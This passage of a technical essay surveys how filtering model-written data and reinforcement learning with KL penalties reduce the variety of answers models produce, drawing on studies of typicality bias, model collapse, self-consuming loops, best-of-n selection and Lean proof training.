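Their re-evaluation does not cover the tests of reward models and judges, so the correlations in the table are unaffected. It does show that the answers include many unusual metaphors, each of them rare, that a filter could remove. If the answers formed only two groups, there would be no unusual metaphors to lose.

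### Do people prefer typical text?

Reward models learn from human choices, and people may like writing just because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They looked for it in HelpSteer, a data set in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

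They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of the form

r = r_true + α · log p

where r_true is the real quality of the answer, p is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. If people cared only about quality, α would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far beyond what chance would produce. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning, which means it would win about 59% of the time against an answer that was otherwise equal. That is close to the 60 to 40 vote in the previous section, and best-of-n could exaggerate it in the same way.

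Some of the measured preference may be reasonable. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clear writing may well be more predictable. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in four more preference data sets, where annotators preferred the more typical answer in 54 to 62% of pairs. However, they did not match those pairs for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people annotated one of the data sets.

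The bias should matter most when many answers are equally good, because it then acts as a tiebreaker. For RL with a KL penalty of weight β, Zhang and colleagues show that the best possible model's probabilities for equally good answers are the reference model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and then rescaled, where α is the strength of the bias. If α and β were equal, two equally good answers with shares of 80% and 20% would end up at 94% and 6%. The estimate of 0.57 cannot be used directly in this formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the effect would be in the same direction.

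It is less clear that judges share the bias. Earlier studies found that judges favour predictable text, as *Fairness or Fluency?* also describes. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, strengthens this preference. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training and had each version write short stories and judge pairs of them. Training made the stories 7 to 9% more predictable per token in one family and about 24% in the other, as measured by a base model from the opposite family.

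The same training hardly changed how the models judged stories. When they were asked which of two stories was better, no model's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point after training. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Still, in these two model families, the narrowing was mainly in what the models wrote.

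Nik Khah and Bahreini found that asking the judge which story is more creative, as a developer might do to protect unusual answers, worked badly. When asked this, none of the trained judges reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. All of them reliably preferred the story when asked which was better.

### Rare answers can be missing by chance

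An answer can also be lost before any filter sees it. If the generator writes a particular answer with probability p, the chance that none of n independent samples contains it is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Probability of the answer | Missing from 16 samples | Missing from 64 | Missing from 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 4% | almost never |
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 77% |

Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors indicate roughly how common unusual but valid answers are. In a separate set of 750 answers from 15 newer models, seven (just under 1%) compared time to a book. A random draw of 16 answers from that set would include none of those seven 86% of the time.

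Filtering can remove rare valid answers that sampling did produce. If an answer has a 1% probability and the model samples 16 answers per prompt, there is an 85% chance that the rare answer never appears. A filter that rejects it half the time raises the chance that it is missing from the training data to 92%. Best-of-16 keeps only one answer per prompt, so even with an unbiased filter, the rare answer would be missing 99% of the time.

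Chance has an advantage over a biased filter because it does not favour any kind of answer. Across 1,000 similar prompts with 16 samples each, an answer with a probability of 1% would still make up about 1% of the samples and appear at least once for roughly 150 of the prompts. Rare answers can also be common as a group. If a question has 30 good answers with a probability of 1% each, 16 samples will contain four or five of them on average. A model trained on many such prompts could still learn that unusual answers are welcome, even though the data for any one prompt would omit most of them.

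A developer would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that has a 1% probability. Taking more samples helps if the filter keeps every answer above a threshold, but under best-of-n it also amplifies any bias in the scores. Changing the prompt may take less compute. Zhang and colleagues asked models to write several answers at once and state a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by their measure. In one example, five separate requests for a joke about cars all produced the same joke about getting a flat tyre from a fork in the road, while the new prompt produced five different jokes. A filter that preferred familiar text could still select the flat tyre joke.

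## What happens when filtering is repeated?

Some developers repeat the filtering, with the trained model as the next generator. If training copies the filtered distribution exactly, and each kind of answer keeps its acceptance rate, every round multiplies an answer's share by that rate again. After t rounds,

q_t(y) = p(y) · a(y)^t / Z_t

where Z_t rescales the shares so that they add up to one. Here are the later rounds of the four-answer example. The last column gives the long-run result for a filter that accepts every kind of correct answer at 0.9.

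| Kind of answer | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | Equal acceptance, many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 50% | 74% | 86% | 97.7% | 62.5% |
| Hedged, correct | 20% | 15% | 9% | 1.2% | 25% |
| Unusual, correct | 10% | 8% | 5% | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| Wrong | 20% | 3% | 0.4% | almost none | almost none |

The filter accepts hedged answers half as often as plain ones, so the ratio of hedged to plain answers halves each round, from 2:5 at the start to 1:80 after five. Most of the benefit comes in the first round. The next four rounds can only remove the 3% of wrong answers that are left, but they also remove more than nine tenths of the remaining hedged answers. A developer would probably see this as progress, because the overall pass rate rises from 61% in the first round to 88% in the fifth.

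Best-of-n compounds faster. Each answer kept in the first round is the best of n, so the winner of the second round is the best of n groups of n. With perfect copying and no ties, two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-16, and five rounds are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024.

### Selection and chance

Repeated training can also lose answers that the filter accepts as readily as any other. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) treats training on a finite sample of a model's own text as a case of the Wright-Fisher process, a standard model in population genetics in which each generation is a random sample from the one before. A rare answer's expected share stays the same, but its actual share varies randomly, with a variance of p(1 − p)/M per round for a share p and a sample of size M. If a sample misses a rare answer (the previous section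 gave the odds), a closed loop loses it permanently, because a model that matched the sample perfectly would never write it.

One measure of diversity is the chance that two randomly chosen answers are of different kinds. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), this kind of resampling removes, on average, 1/N of the remaining diversity each round, where N is the sample size. Ten rounds would leave about 52% of the original diversity if 16 answers to a prompt are kept each round, and about 99% if 1,000 are kept.

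If the loop ran long enough, only one kind of answer would be left, whether the cause was unequal acceptance or chance. Unequal acceptance would leave the kind with the highest acceptance rate, while chance alone could leave any kind. For example, a kind with a 10% share would have a 10% chance of being the one left. Running the loop several times would help to tell the causes apart, because unequal acceptance removes the same answers each time and chance does not. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but does not change the filter's acceptance rates.

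The two causes also work together. At the start of the example, a sample of 64 answers would almost certainly include a hedged one. After five rounds of selection, a sample of the same size would include none 46% of the time.

Keeping some of the old data slows the random loss. Riis shows that replacing only half of the text each round cuts the variance to a quarter, and a form missing from the new half can survive in the old half.

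### One reward, many rounds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known theorem on repeated filtering. In its model, the generator writes K candidates and a user picks one, choosing candidate x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two candidates to K. The next generator trains only on the picks and reproduces their distribution exactly.

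When K is large, each round multiplies an answer's share by e^r(x) divided by the current average of e^r. Here e^r takes the place of the acceptance rate, so after t rounds the share is proportional to p(x) · e^(t·r(x)). Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is also the best solution to the RL objective with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/t. More rounds of filtering are therefore equivalent to a weaker penalty. When K is smaller, each round changes the shares less, since no answer's share can grow by more than a factor of K.

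They then prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max)

where r_max is the highest reward within the first generator's reach. The average keeps rising as long as the answers differ in reward. It cannot pass its maximum, so the variance has to shrink to zero, and in the limit all the probability lies on answers with the highest reward.

Repeated filtering can preserve several answers if they tie for the highest reward and the first generator gave each of them some probability. These answers keep their original proportions relative to one another, so a verifier that passes every valid answer equally would preserve all of them. A reward model that gives decimal scores rarely produces exact ties, so filtering with it would eventually favour very few answers.

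Repeating a rule that looked fair in a single round also shrinks the minority answer's share. In the earlier vote of 60 to 40, accepting each answer with a probability equal to its share of the vote left the minority answer with 40% of the data. A second round would leave it with 31%, a fifth with 12% and a tenth with under 2%.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each round, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures and the filter kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing only aeroplanes, as expected. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it assigned to the picture. This reward did not target any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix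 of classes became steadily more uneven over the rounds.

### Mixing in other data

The outcome changes if each round also includes data from a fixed reference source, such as real data or the first generator's unfiltered output. Let λ be the ratio of filtered to reference data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r still ends up above its value in the reference data. If λ is less than 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference distribution also never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). This condition is strict, since with K = 4 filtered answers must make up less than a quarter of the training data.

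For any λ, reference data always makes up 1/(1 + λ) of the mixture, so no answer's share can fall below that fraction of its reference share. In the CIFAR-10 test with the confidence reward, mixing two parts reference data with one part filtered data kept the classes roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

The kind of data the developer adds matters as well as the amount. If half of each round's data in the four-answer example came unfiltered from the first generator, the shares would settle near 67% plain, 15% hedged, 8% unusual and 11% wrong. The hedged answers would survive, but so would many of the errors the filter was meant to remove. Adding checked, human-written answers instead would avoid this tradeoff.

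### Two rewards that disagree

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri et al., 2026) changes one part of this model. For each pick, the filter uses reward 1 with probability q and reward 2 otherwise. The two rewards might represent helpfulness and safety, or two different groups of users. Under certain conditions, the loop then keeps both the answers that reward 1 favours and those that reward 2 favours, without any outside data.

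Call the near-best answers under each reward its region. The two regions must not overlap, and the first generator must already write answers in both. Answers outside the regions must lose share in every round. The last condition concerns leakage, meaning that a pick under one reward lands in the other reward's region. Let g₁ be the least amount by which reward 1 scores its own region above region 2, let g₂ be the same for reward 2, and define κ₁ = e^(−g₁) and κ₂ = e^(−g₂). If region 1's share settles down with both regions still present, it lies between

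(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂)

With q = 0.5 and gaps of 3 points, this is between 47% and 53%. As the gaps grow, the share approaches q.

Falahati and colleagues also prove that neither region disappears if q is greater than κ₁ and 1 − q is greater than κ₂. This guarantee covers a small group only if its preferences are strong. At q = 0.1, the minority's reward has to score the majority's favourites at least 2.3 points below the minority's own. If each group's reward favoured its own region by only 1 point, and every answer in a region had the same scores, the update rule implies that at the same q, a small share of answers in the minority's region would shrink by about 40% per round, because the minority would too often pick the majority's answers.

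Falahati and colleagues interpret the limit as a Nash bargain, a standard solution for dividing gains between two parties. Each side's fallback is what it would get if the other side's answers filled the whole distribution. The solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks, with side 1's gain raised to the power q and side 2's to the power 1 − q. If region 1 has share α, side 1's gain is proportional to α and side 2's to 1 − α, so the product is largest at α = q. This does not show that the outcome is fair, because the developer chooses q and the comparison covers only mixtures of the two regions' answers.

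Answers that neither reward favours still disappear at a geometric rate. Adding a safety reward to a helpfulness reward would not preserve hedged answers if they scored low on both. Falahati and colleagues saw this effect in one of their image experiments, which used three learned reward models. When they left the aesthetic model out of the mixture, the variation in aesthetic scores fell to about the level they saw with a single reward.

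The other experiments support the general idea more strongly than the exact shares. In a two-dimensional simulation, both regions survived when they were far apart and merged into a compromise when they were close. The shares followed q, but the simulated model had exactly two components after the early rounds, which favored that outcome.

On CIFAR-10, each reward favoured one class. Going from one reward to five raised the entropy of the classes, a measure of how evenly the pictures were spread over them, from 0.03 to 1.69 (an even spread over all ten would be 2.30). With uneven weights, the pictures were much less varied than the theory suggests. A 30/70 mixture of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, but rewards weighted in those proportions gave 0.036, which means that more than 99% of the pictures were in the class the majority preferred.

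The experiment closest to alignment training used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds of 500 answers. Filtering for helpfulness alone made the model less safe, and filtering for safety alone made it less helpful. Alternating between the two kept both at competitive levels. With alternation, about 60% of the word pairs in the model's output were distinct, compared with 47 to 49% when filtering for only one. This measures how varied the wording was, not whether hedged answers or minority opinions survived.

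### When the filter makes mistakes

Researchers first became interested in filtering model-written data partly because of model collapse, the decline in performance that can follow when models train on model output. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2025) examines how good a filter has to be to prevent collapse, but covers only a single round of selection.

In the theory, a generator labels examples as one of two classes and is wrong with probability p. The filter keeps right labels at a rate φ and wrong labels at a rate ψ. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept labels becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

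p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and completely inaccurate if p is above it. The threshold is the point at which kept right labels, (1 − p)φ, just outnumber kept wrong ones, pψ. A filter can therefore make many mistakes and still work. Without any filter the threshold is 50%, and with a perfect one it is 100%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on a small model that computes the eigenvalues of matrices. Without a filter, training on even 10 million model-written examples produced a worse model than the original generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, equivalent to a filter that keeps every right answer and 54% of the wrong ones.

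A stronger model was not always a better filter. Feng and colleagues tried using a fine-tuned Llama 3 to select training data from news summaries written by Llama 2. The fine-tuned Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but training on its selections worked about as well as training on random ones. Training on Llama 2's own selections produced a model better than the Llama 2 that wrote the summaries.

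A filter can prevent collapse in this sense without preserving variety. In the four-answer example, the filter keeps about 74% of all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so p* is 0.88. Accepting hedged and unusual answers as often as plain ones would raise p* only to 0.90, so a developer who chose filters by p* would see little difference between the two.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply an imperfect filter over many rounds of linear regression, where a model estimates the slope of a relationship from noisy points. The filter has its own estimate of the slope and rejects points too far from it. Early rounds usually help when the model's first estimate is poor, because the filter supplies information that the model lacked. In the long run, the model's estimate converges to the filter's, whether or not the filter's is right.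 A stricter filter changes how fast the model's estimate converges, but not the value it converges to.

Filters may also be wrong because someone has tampered with them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) extend the model of Ferbach and colleagues by adding malicious users, who make a fraction of the picks according to their own reward. The average true reward still rises if the malicious users' reward has a positive covariance with it, but if the covariance is negative, the average is no longer guaranteed to rise and may fall.

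Wei and Zhang ranked the ten CIFAR-10 classes by preference and flipped 20% of the preference comparisons. When they chose the flips at random, the model still made a reasonable number of pictures from the favourite classes, though results varied between runs. When they chose the flips to do the most damage, it mostly made pictures from the least-liked classes. Mixing in real data moved the model's output back towards the real distribution but did not restore the users' preferences. Wei and Zhang warn that a defence based on removing outliers could discard the sincere preferences of minority groups.

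The covariance condition does not depend on malice, so a judge with an unintended bias against hedging would have the same effect as a saboteur that gave the same scores.

### How real training differs

Real models do not copy their training data perfectly. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained networks with the Wright-Fisher process and concludes that a real learner behaves like random sampling plus a measurable bias of its own. This bias can differ between models. *Break Step* (2026) put several language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters through the same loop, which kept 2,100 of 4,200 texts per round and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The variety of words fell much faster in some models than in others. Formulas that contain only the filter and the starting shares cannot predict such differences.

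Repeated filtering can do more damage when a model copies its training data imperfectly. Suppose a filter always accepts or always rejects a given answer. If a model reproduced the kept answers exactly, a second round would remove nothing, but a real model learns their general style and writes new answers in it. If the filter again rejects half of the hedged answers, hedging declines further. The same thing happens in Yi and colleagues' regression, where each new estimate produces more noisy points for the filter to trim.

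The reward may also change between rounds, since developers retrain reward models and rewrite judges' instructions. This could interrupt a steady bias or replace it with another. But in some methods, the model supervises itself. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) examines an RL method that rewards answers for agreeing with the model's own majority vote. As the majority grows, the reward favours it more reliably, and correct alternatives become harder to recover.

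The number of rounds is usually small. *Semantic Voting* (2025) found that a self-improvement method reduced variety of meaning more than variety of vocabulary, but plays down the concern because repeated self-training is rare in practice. *Learning to Reason and Use Tools through Unsupervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) did repeat it, training a shopping assistant on conversations that a judge had given the top score. The first round increased the number of top-scoring conversations by 55% for fashion and 43% for furniture. Later gains were smaller, and the developers stopped after five rounds because the sixth made the model worse. Ferbach and colleagues' theorem would predict shrinking gains, though the model may simply have run out of easy improvements.

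Stopping early avoids reaching the limits in the theorems, but much of the loss can already have happened by then. In the four-answer example, two rounds cut the hedged share by more than half.

If each round uses new questions, losing an answer to an old question by chance matters little. But a bias against a style probably carries over, because the model answers the new questions in the style it has already learned. Adding fresh or older answers helps more with this bias than new questions do. Meta, for example, added the best answers from earlier rounds back into Llama 2's training data.

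Even data from outside the loop may come from similar models. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that when models train on each other's output as well as real data, they become more alike. The paper doesn't model filtering, but if several developers filtered with similar judges, answers removed from one developer's data would often be missing from the others' data too.

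## How does training on filtered answers differ from reinforcement learning?

Suppose a filter gives an answer a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In REINFORCE, the simplest form of reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, and each one moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes that answer more probable, by an amount proportional to its reward. An answer with a reward of 0 therefore has no effect, and the first update is the same as in fine-tuning on the kept answers, apart from its size. After that, RL samples new answers from the updated model, while filtered fine-tuning continues with answers from the original model.

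Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection exact. RL tries to maximise the pass rate of the trained model, π. One can calculate that pass rate from the generator's answers by weighting each passing answer by π(y)/p(y), its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the generator. Since x ≥ 1 + log x for any positive x,

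pass rate of π ≥ E[r(y) · log π(y)] + constant

where r is the reward and the average is over the generator's answers. Filtered fine-tuning maximises the right-hand side, so it raises a lower bound on what RL maximises. The two sides are equal when π is the generator, and the bound becomes looser as π moves away from it.

In Qin and Springenberg's example, the left lever of a machine pays out half the time and the right lever always does. A generator that pulls each equally often wins 75% of the time. Two thirds of its winning pulls are on the right lever, so a model fine-tuned on those pulls chooses the right lever two thirds of the time and wins 83% of the time. RL would train the model to choose the right lever every time. Qin and Springenberg conclude that filtered fine-tuning can't use the information in failures.

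That is a clear disadvantage when the left lever is worse. But if the left lever stands for a valid hedged answer that the filter accepts half as often as a plain one, filtered fine-tuning only reduces the share of hedged answers from a half to a third, while RL eventually eliminates them.

In the four-answer example, filtered fine-tuning multiplies each answer's share by its acceptance rate a(y). If RL uses the filter's accept-or-reject decision as its reward, the best solution under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each share by e^(a(y)/β) instead.

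| Kind of answer | Generator | Filtered fine-tuning | RL, β = 0.35 | RL, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 50% | 74% | 82% | 99.2% |
| Hedged, correct | 20% | 15% | 9% | 0.4% |
| Unusual, correct | 10% | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Wrong | 20% | 3% | 3% | 0.01% |

With β = 0.35, RL leaves about as many wrong answers as filtered fine-tuning but fewer hedged ones. Fine-tuning halves the ratio of hedged to plain answers, while RL divides it by 3.6 here because its effect depends on the difference between the acceptance rates.

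Developers can move filtered fine-tuning closer to RL by giving more weight to kept answers that have become more probable under the model during training. Qin and Springenberg did this with 1,000 curated reasoning examples and a 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 60.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 64.1% on a set of science questions, and from 56.7% to 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a difference of three problems out of 30. In the lever example, the same weighting makes the model pull only the right lever. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related method, which weights by token probabilities, helped in some reasoning domains but was unstable elsewhere.

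Ordinary filtered fine-tuning preserves variety partly because it is a weak optimiser. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training without negative examples keeps a model closer to the distribution that produced its data, which limits its progress until the developer draws new samples.

### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order. For the filtered distribution q and the trained model π, the two versions are

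forward KL = Σ q(y) · log(q(y)/π(y))

reverse KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/q(y))

Kruszewski and colleagues show that rejection-sampling fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence. This divergence averages over the valid answers, so it is large if the model almost never writes one of them, and infinite if there is one it can't write. The reverse KL divergence averages over the answers that the model writes, so a valid answer that the model never writes adds nothing.

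RL with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL, but not to q itself. As Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out, the reverse KL to q is infinite for any model that gives wrong answers some probability, and every standard language model does. The target of RL is a softened version of q:

q_β(y) = p(y) · e^(v(y)/β) / Z_β

Here v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Z_β makes the probabilities add up to one. The softened target raises the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. It scales all right answers by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. As β approaches zero, the probability of wrong answers goes to zero and the softened target becomes the filtered distribution. Filtered fine-tuning and RL would then give the same result, given perfect optimisation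 and a model that could represent any distribution.

Real models can only approximate these targets, and the direction of the KL divergence affects which approximation is best. In a small example from Kruszewski and colleagues, a generator writes three answers about equally often, and the first and third are right. The filtered distribution has two peaks of 50% each. The table compares three models that approximate it imperfectly.

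| Probability of answers 1, 2 (wrong) and 3 | Forward KL to the filtered distribution | Reverse KL to the softened target, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 34%, 33% | 0.42 | 2.98 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.57 | 1.05 |
| 1%, 10%, 89% | 1.67 | 1.31 |

The last model is by far the worst by the forward KL, because it has almost stopped writing one of the two right answers. The reverse KL rates it far better than the first model, which writes both right answers equally often but is wrong 34% of the time. The forward KL has its own drawback, since it ranks the inaccurate first model best.

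The RL objective also penalizes a loss of variety. If a model that is always right drops one of two equal peaks, its KL divergence from the generator rises by log 2, and the objective falls by β · log 2. With β = 0.1 that is about 0.07, so dropping a peak increases the objective only if it raises the pass rate by more than about 7 percentage points. With β = 0.001, a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point is enough.

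Dymetman similarly compares two imperfect models. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the right answers in their original proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but gives one answer 88% of the probability. At any β below about 0.064, the second model scores higher on the RL objective. Lowering β brings the RL target closer to the filtered distribution, but it can push a model of limited flexibility further from that distribution.

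### When there is no penalty

Some developers set β to zero because they consider the KL penalty too restrictive for long chains of thought. Every model that is always right then gets the maximum reward, whether it produces one correct answer or a thousand different ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that training has no gradient among such models, so the course of training determines which one it reaches. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the stronger claim that maximising average reward itself creates pressure to collapse onto one outcome, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure.

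These two accounts are compatible. Suppose a model has one adjustable score for each answer and starts with two right answers at 50% and 30% and a wrong one at 20%. The RL gradient raises the score of each right answer in proportion to its current probability, so the more common one gains faster. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, the ratio between the right answers has grown from 5:3 to nearly 4:1, even though the objective rewards both equally.

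### The Lean experiment

Kruszewski and colleagues tested these ideas in Lean, a language for formal proofs with its own proof checker. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write Lean code. The data came from 10,000 solvable problems, of which they kept 200 for testing. They trained for 200 steps with 512 proofs per step.

Their method has a setting, α, that moves smoothly from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single proof is correct, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 proofs is correct.

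| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Forward KL (α = 0) | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| Nearly reverse KL (α = 0.999) | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |

GRPO without a penalty raised pass@1 by almost 15 points, but with 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 11 fewer of the 200 test problems than the starting model. The starting model already matched it at 16 attempts. GRPO made many problems of medium or high difficulty easy, while others of the same difficulty went from solvable to unsolved. With α = 0.25 or the strong penalty, fewer problems became easier, but only three became unsolved.

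The proofs also became less varied under GRPO. The entropy of the proof steps, which measures how evenly a model uses different commands, was 2.81 in the starting model, 2.64 after training with the forward KL, and 1.64 after GRPO. For one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times.

Pass@256 improved on the starting model by only three or four problems, which could easily be chance. The difference from GRPO is larger and changes fairly steadily with α. But GRPO with a strong penalty got almost the same results as the forward KL, so changing the direction of the divergence is not the only way to keep rare proofs. Both approaches lost more than half of GRPO's gain in single-attempt accuracy.

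The experiment also didn't include rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The α = 0 method minimises the same divergence but draws new proofs from the model during training. Fine-tuning uses a fixed pool from the generator, which wastes more samples on failures and can lead to overfitting. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the choice of divergence, on one model and one task, but weaker evidence about filtered fine-tuning as developers practise it. The next section describes other research that compares RFT with GRPO directly.

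An ordinary KL penalty pulls the model back towards the generator's errors as well as its variety. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty that compares the two models only on their correct answers. Over five runs at each setting, this penalty preserved more of the different correct answers than penalties based on entropy, forward KL or reverse KL did, at similar accuracy.

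### The vote of 60 to 40 under RL

The Lean checker accepts every valid proof equally, but a reward model can score valid answers differently. When it does, even a perfectly optimised model produces those answers in different proportions from the generator. In the earlier example of a 60 to 40 vote, the generator gave answers A and B equally often, but the reward model scored A higher by log 1.5.

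RL with a KL penalty makes A 1.5^(1/β) times as common as B, as the second column of the table shows. The last column shows the result when the penalty is instead the forward KL from the generator to the model, a variant that *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses.

| Penalty weight β | Share of B, usual penalty | Share of B, forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
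| 0.5 | 31% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 11% |
| 0.01 | almost none | 1.2% |

With the usual penalty, the minority answer's share declines exponentially as β shrinks. With the forward KL penalty, it eventually falls roughly in proportion to β, which is much slower but still leads to zero. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves in general that once the reward gap is large enough relative to β, nearly all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. In this example, a gap of 50 times β guarantees A at least 99% of the probability. A forward KL penalty therefore protects the minority answer less than minimising forward KL to the filtered distribution does, because the model is still trained to maximise a reward.

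Filtering can reduce B's share as much as RL does. Best-of-4 left B with 6% of the data, about the same as RL with β = 0.15, and best-of-16 matches RL with β = 0.037. The methods differ more when the vote is close. After a vote of 51 to 49, RL with β = 0.1 would leave B at 40%, while best-of-4 would still cut it to 6%. Standard GRPO loses some of RL's benefit in close votes because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which makes a narrow win count as much as a large one.

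The 40% at β = 1 matches the vote only because the generator wrote both answers equally often. If it had started at 80% A and 20% B, the same penalty would leave B with 14%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that without any penalty the model would give only the majority's answer, and proposes a different penalty that makes the model's probabilities match the preferences the reward model has learned. It recommends this only for questions without a single correct answer. The result would also be only as representative as the reward model, and the reward models tested in *Diverging Preferences* were poor at recognising disagreement.

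### What rejected answers contribute

Because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, the model also learns from failures, including false rejections. In the four-answer example, 61% of all answers pass at first, but only 45% of correct hedged ones do, so a correct hedged answer has an average adjusted reward of 0.45 − 0.61 = −0.16. As the model improves, the group average approaches 0.90 and the adjusted reward approaches −0.45. The pressure against hedging therefore grows during training, whereas one round of filtered fine-tuning would have a fixed target, a hedged share of 15%.

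Learning from failures can help preserve variety when the verifier is accurate. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of successes and failures by training two models on only the right answers in some runs and only the wrong ones in others. The training used 7,500 mathematics problems with 8 answers per problem.

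Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on successes raised its single-attempt accuracy but quickly reduced its entropy. With more than 8 attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the original model. Training only on failures kept entropy near its original level and improved results at nearly every number of attempts up to 256, often matching PPO and GRPO. On a standard mathematics test, Qwen3-4B trained only on failures scored 94.0% with one attempt and 98.0% with 64, about the same as with GRPO. Training only on successes did not improve Qwen3-4B.

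Raising the total probability of right answers is equivalent to lowering the total probability of wrong ones, because the two add up to one. With unlimited fresh samples, the two objectives would have identical gradients, so the difference between them must come from small samples and other practical details of training.

Zhu and colleagues trace the difference to the probabilities of individual tokens. Reinforcing a right answer makes its tokens more likely and every alternative less likely, including alternatives that would have led to other right answers. Penalising a wrong answer makes its tokens less likely and shifts probability to the alternatives, mainly those that were already likely.

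Suppose a model always solves a problem and uses two methods equally often. A sample of 8 answers might contain 5 of one method and 3 of the other. Success-only training would make the first method more likely, and the next sample would start from that imbalance. Riis describes this random loss in repeated training. Neither failure-only training nor GRPO would change the model, the former because there are no failures and the latter because every answer's score equals the average.

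Success-only training resembles filtered fine-tuning, but it samples new answers throughout training. This makes it closer to many small rounds of filtering than to one large round, so the result does not show that a single round would narrow a model as much.

Later work supports the effect on entropy more than the effect on accuracy. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models. Training only on successes again reduced entropy and training only on failures kept it higher, but neither worked as well as training on both. A model that had already learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's answers got worse when trained on either alone. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without reasoning when trained only on successes, and ended up writing garbled text when trained only on failures.

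The garbled text illustrates a limit that *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also describes. A failure shows which answer should become less likely, but not which should replace it. The paper's method therefore gives weight to failures only when the same group also contains answers that passed. High entropy doesn't guarantee a variety of valid answers, because nonsense can have high entropy too.

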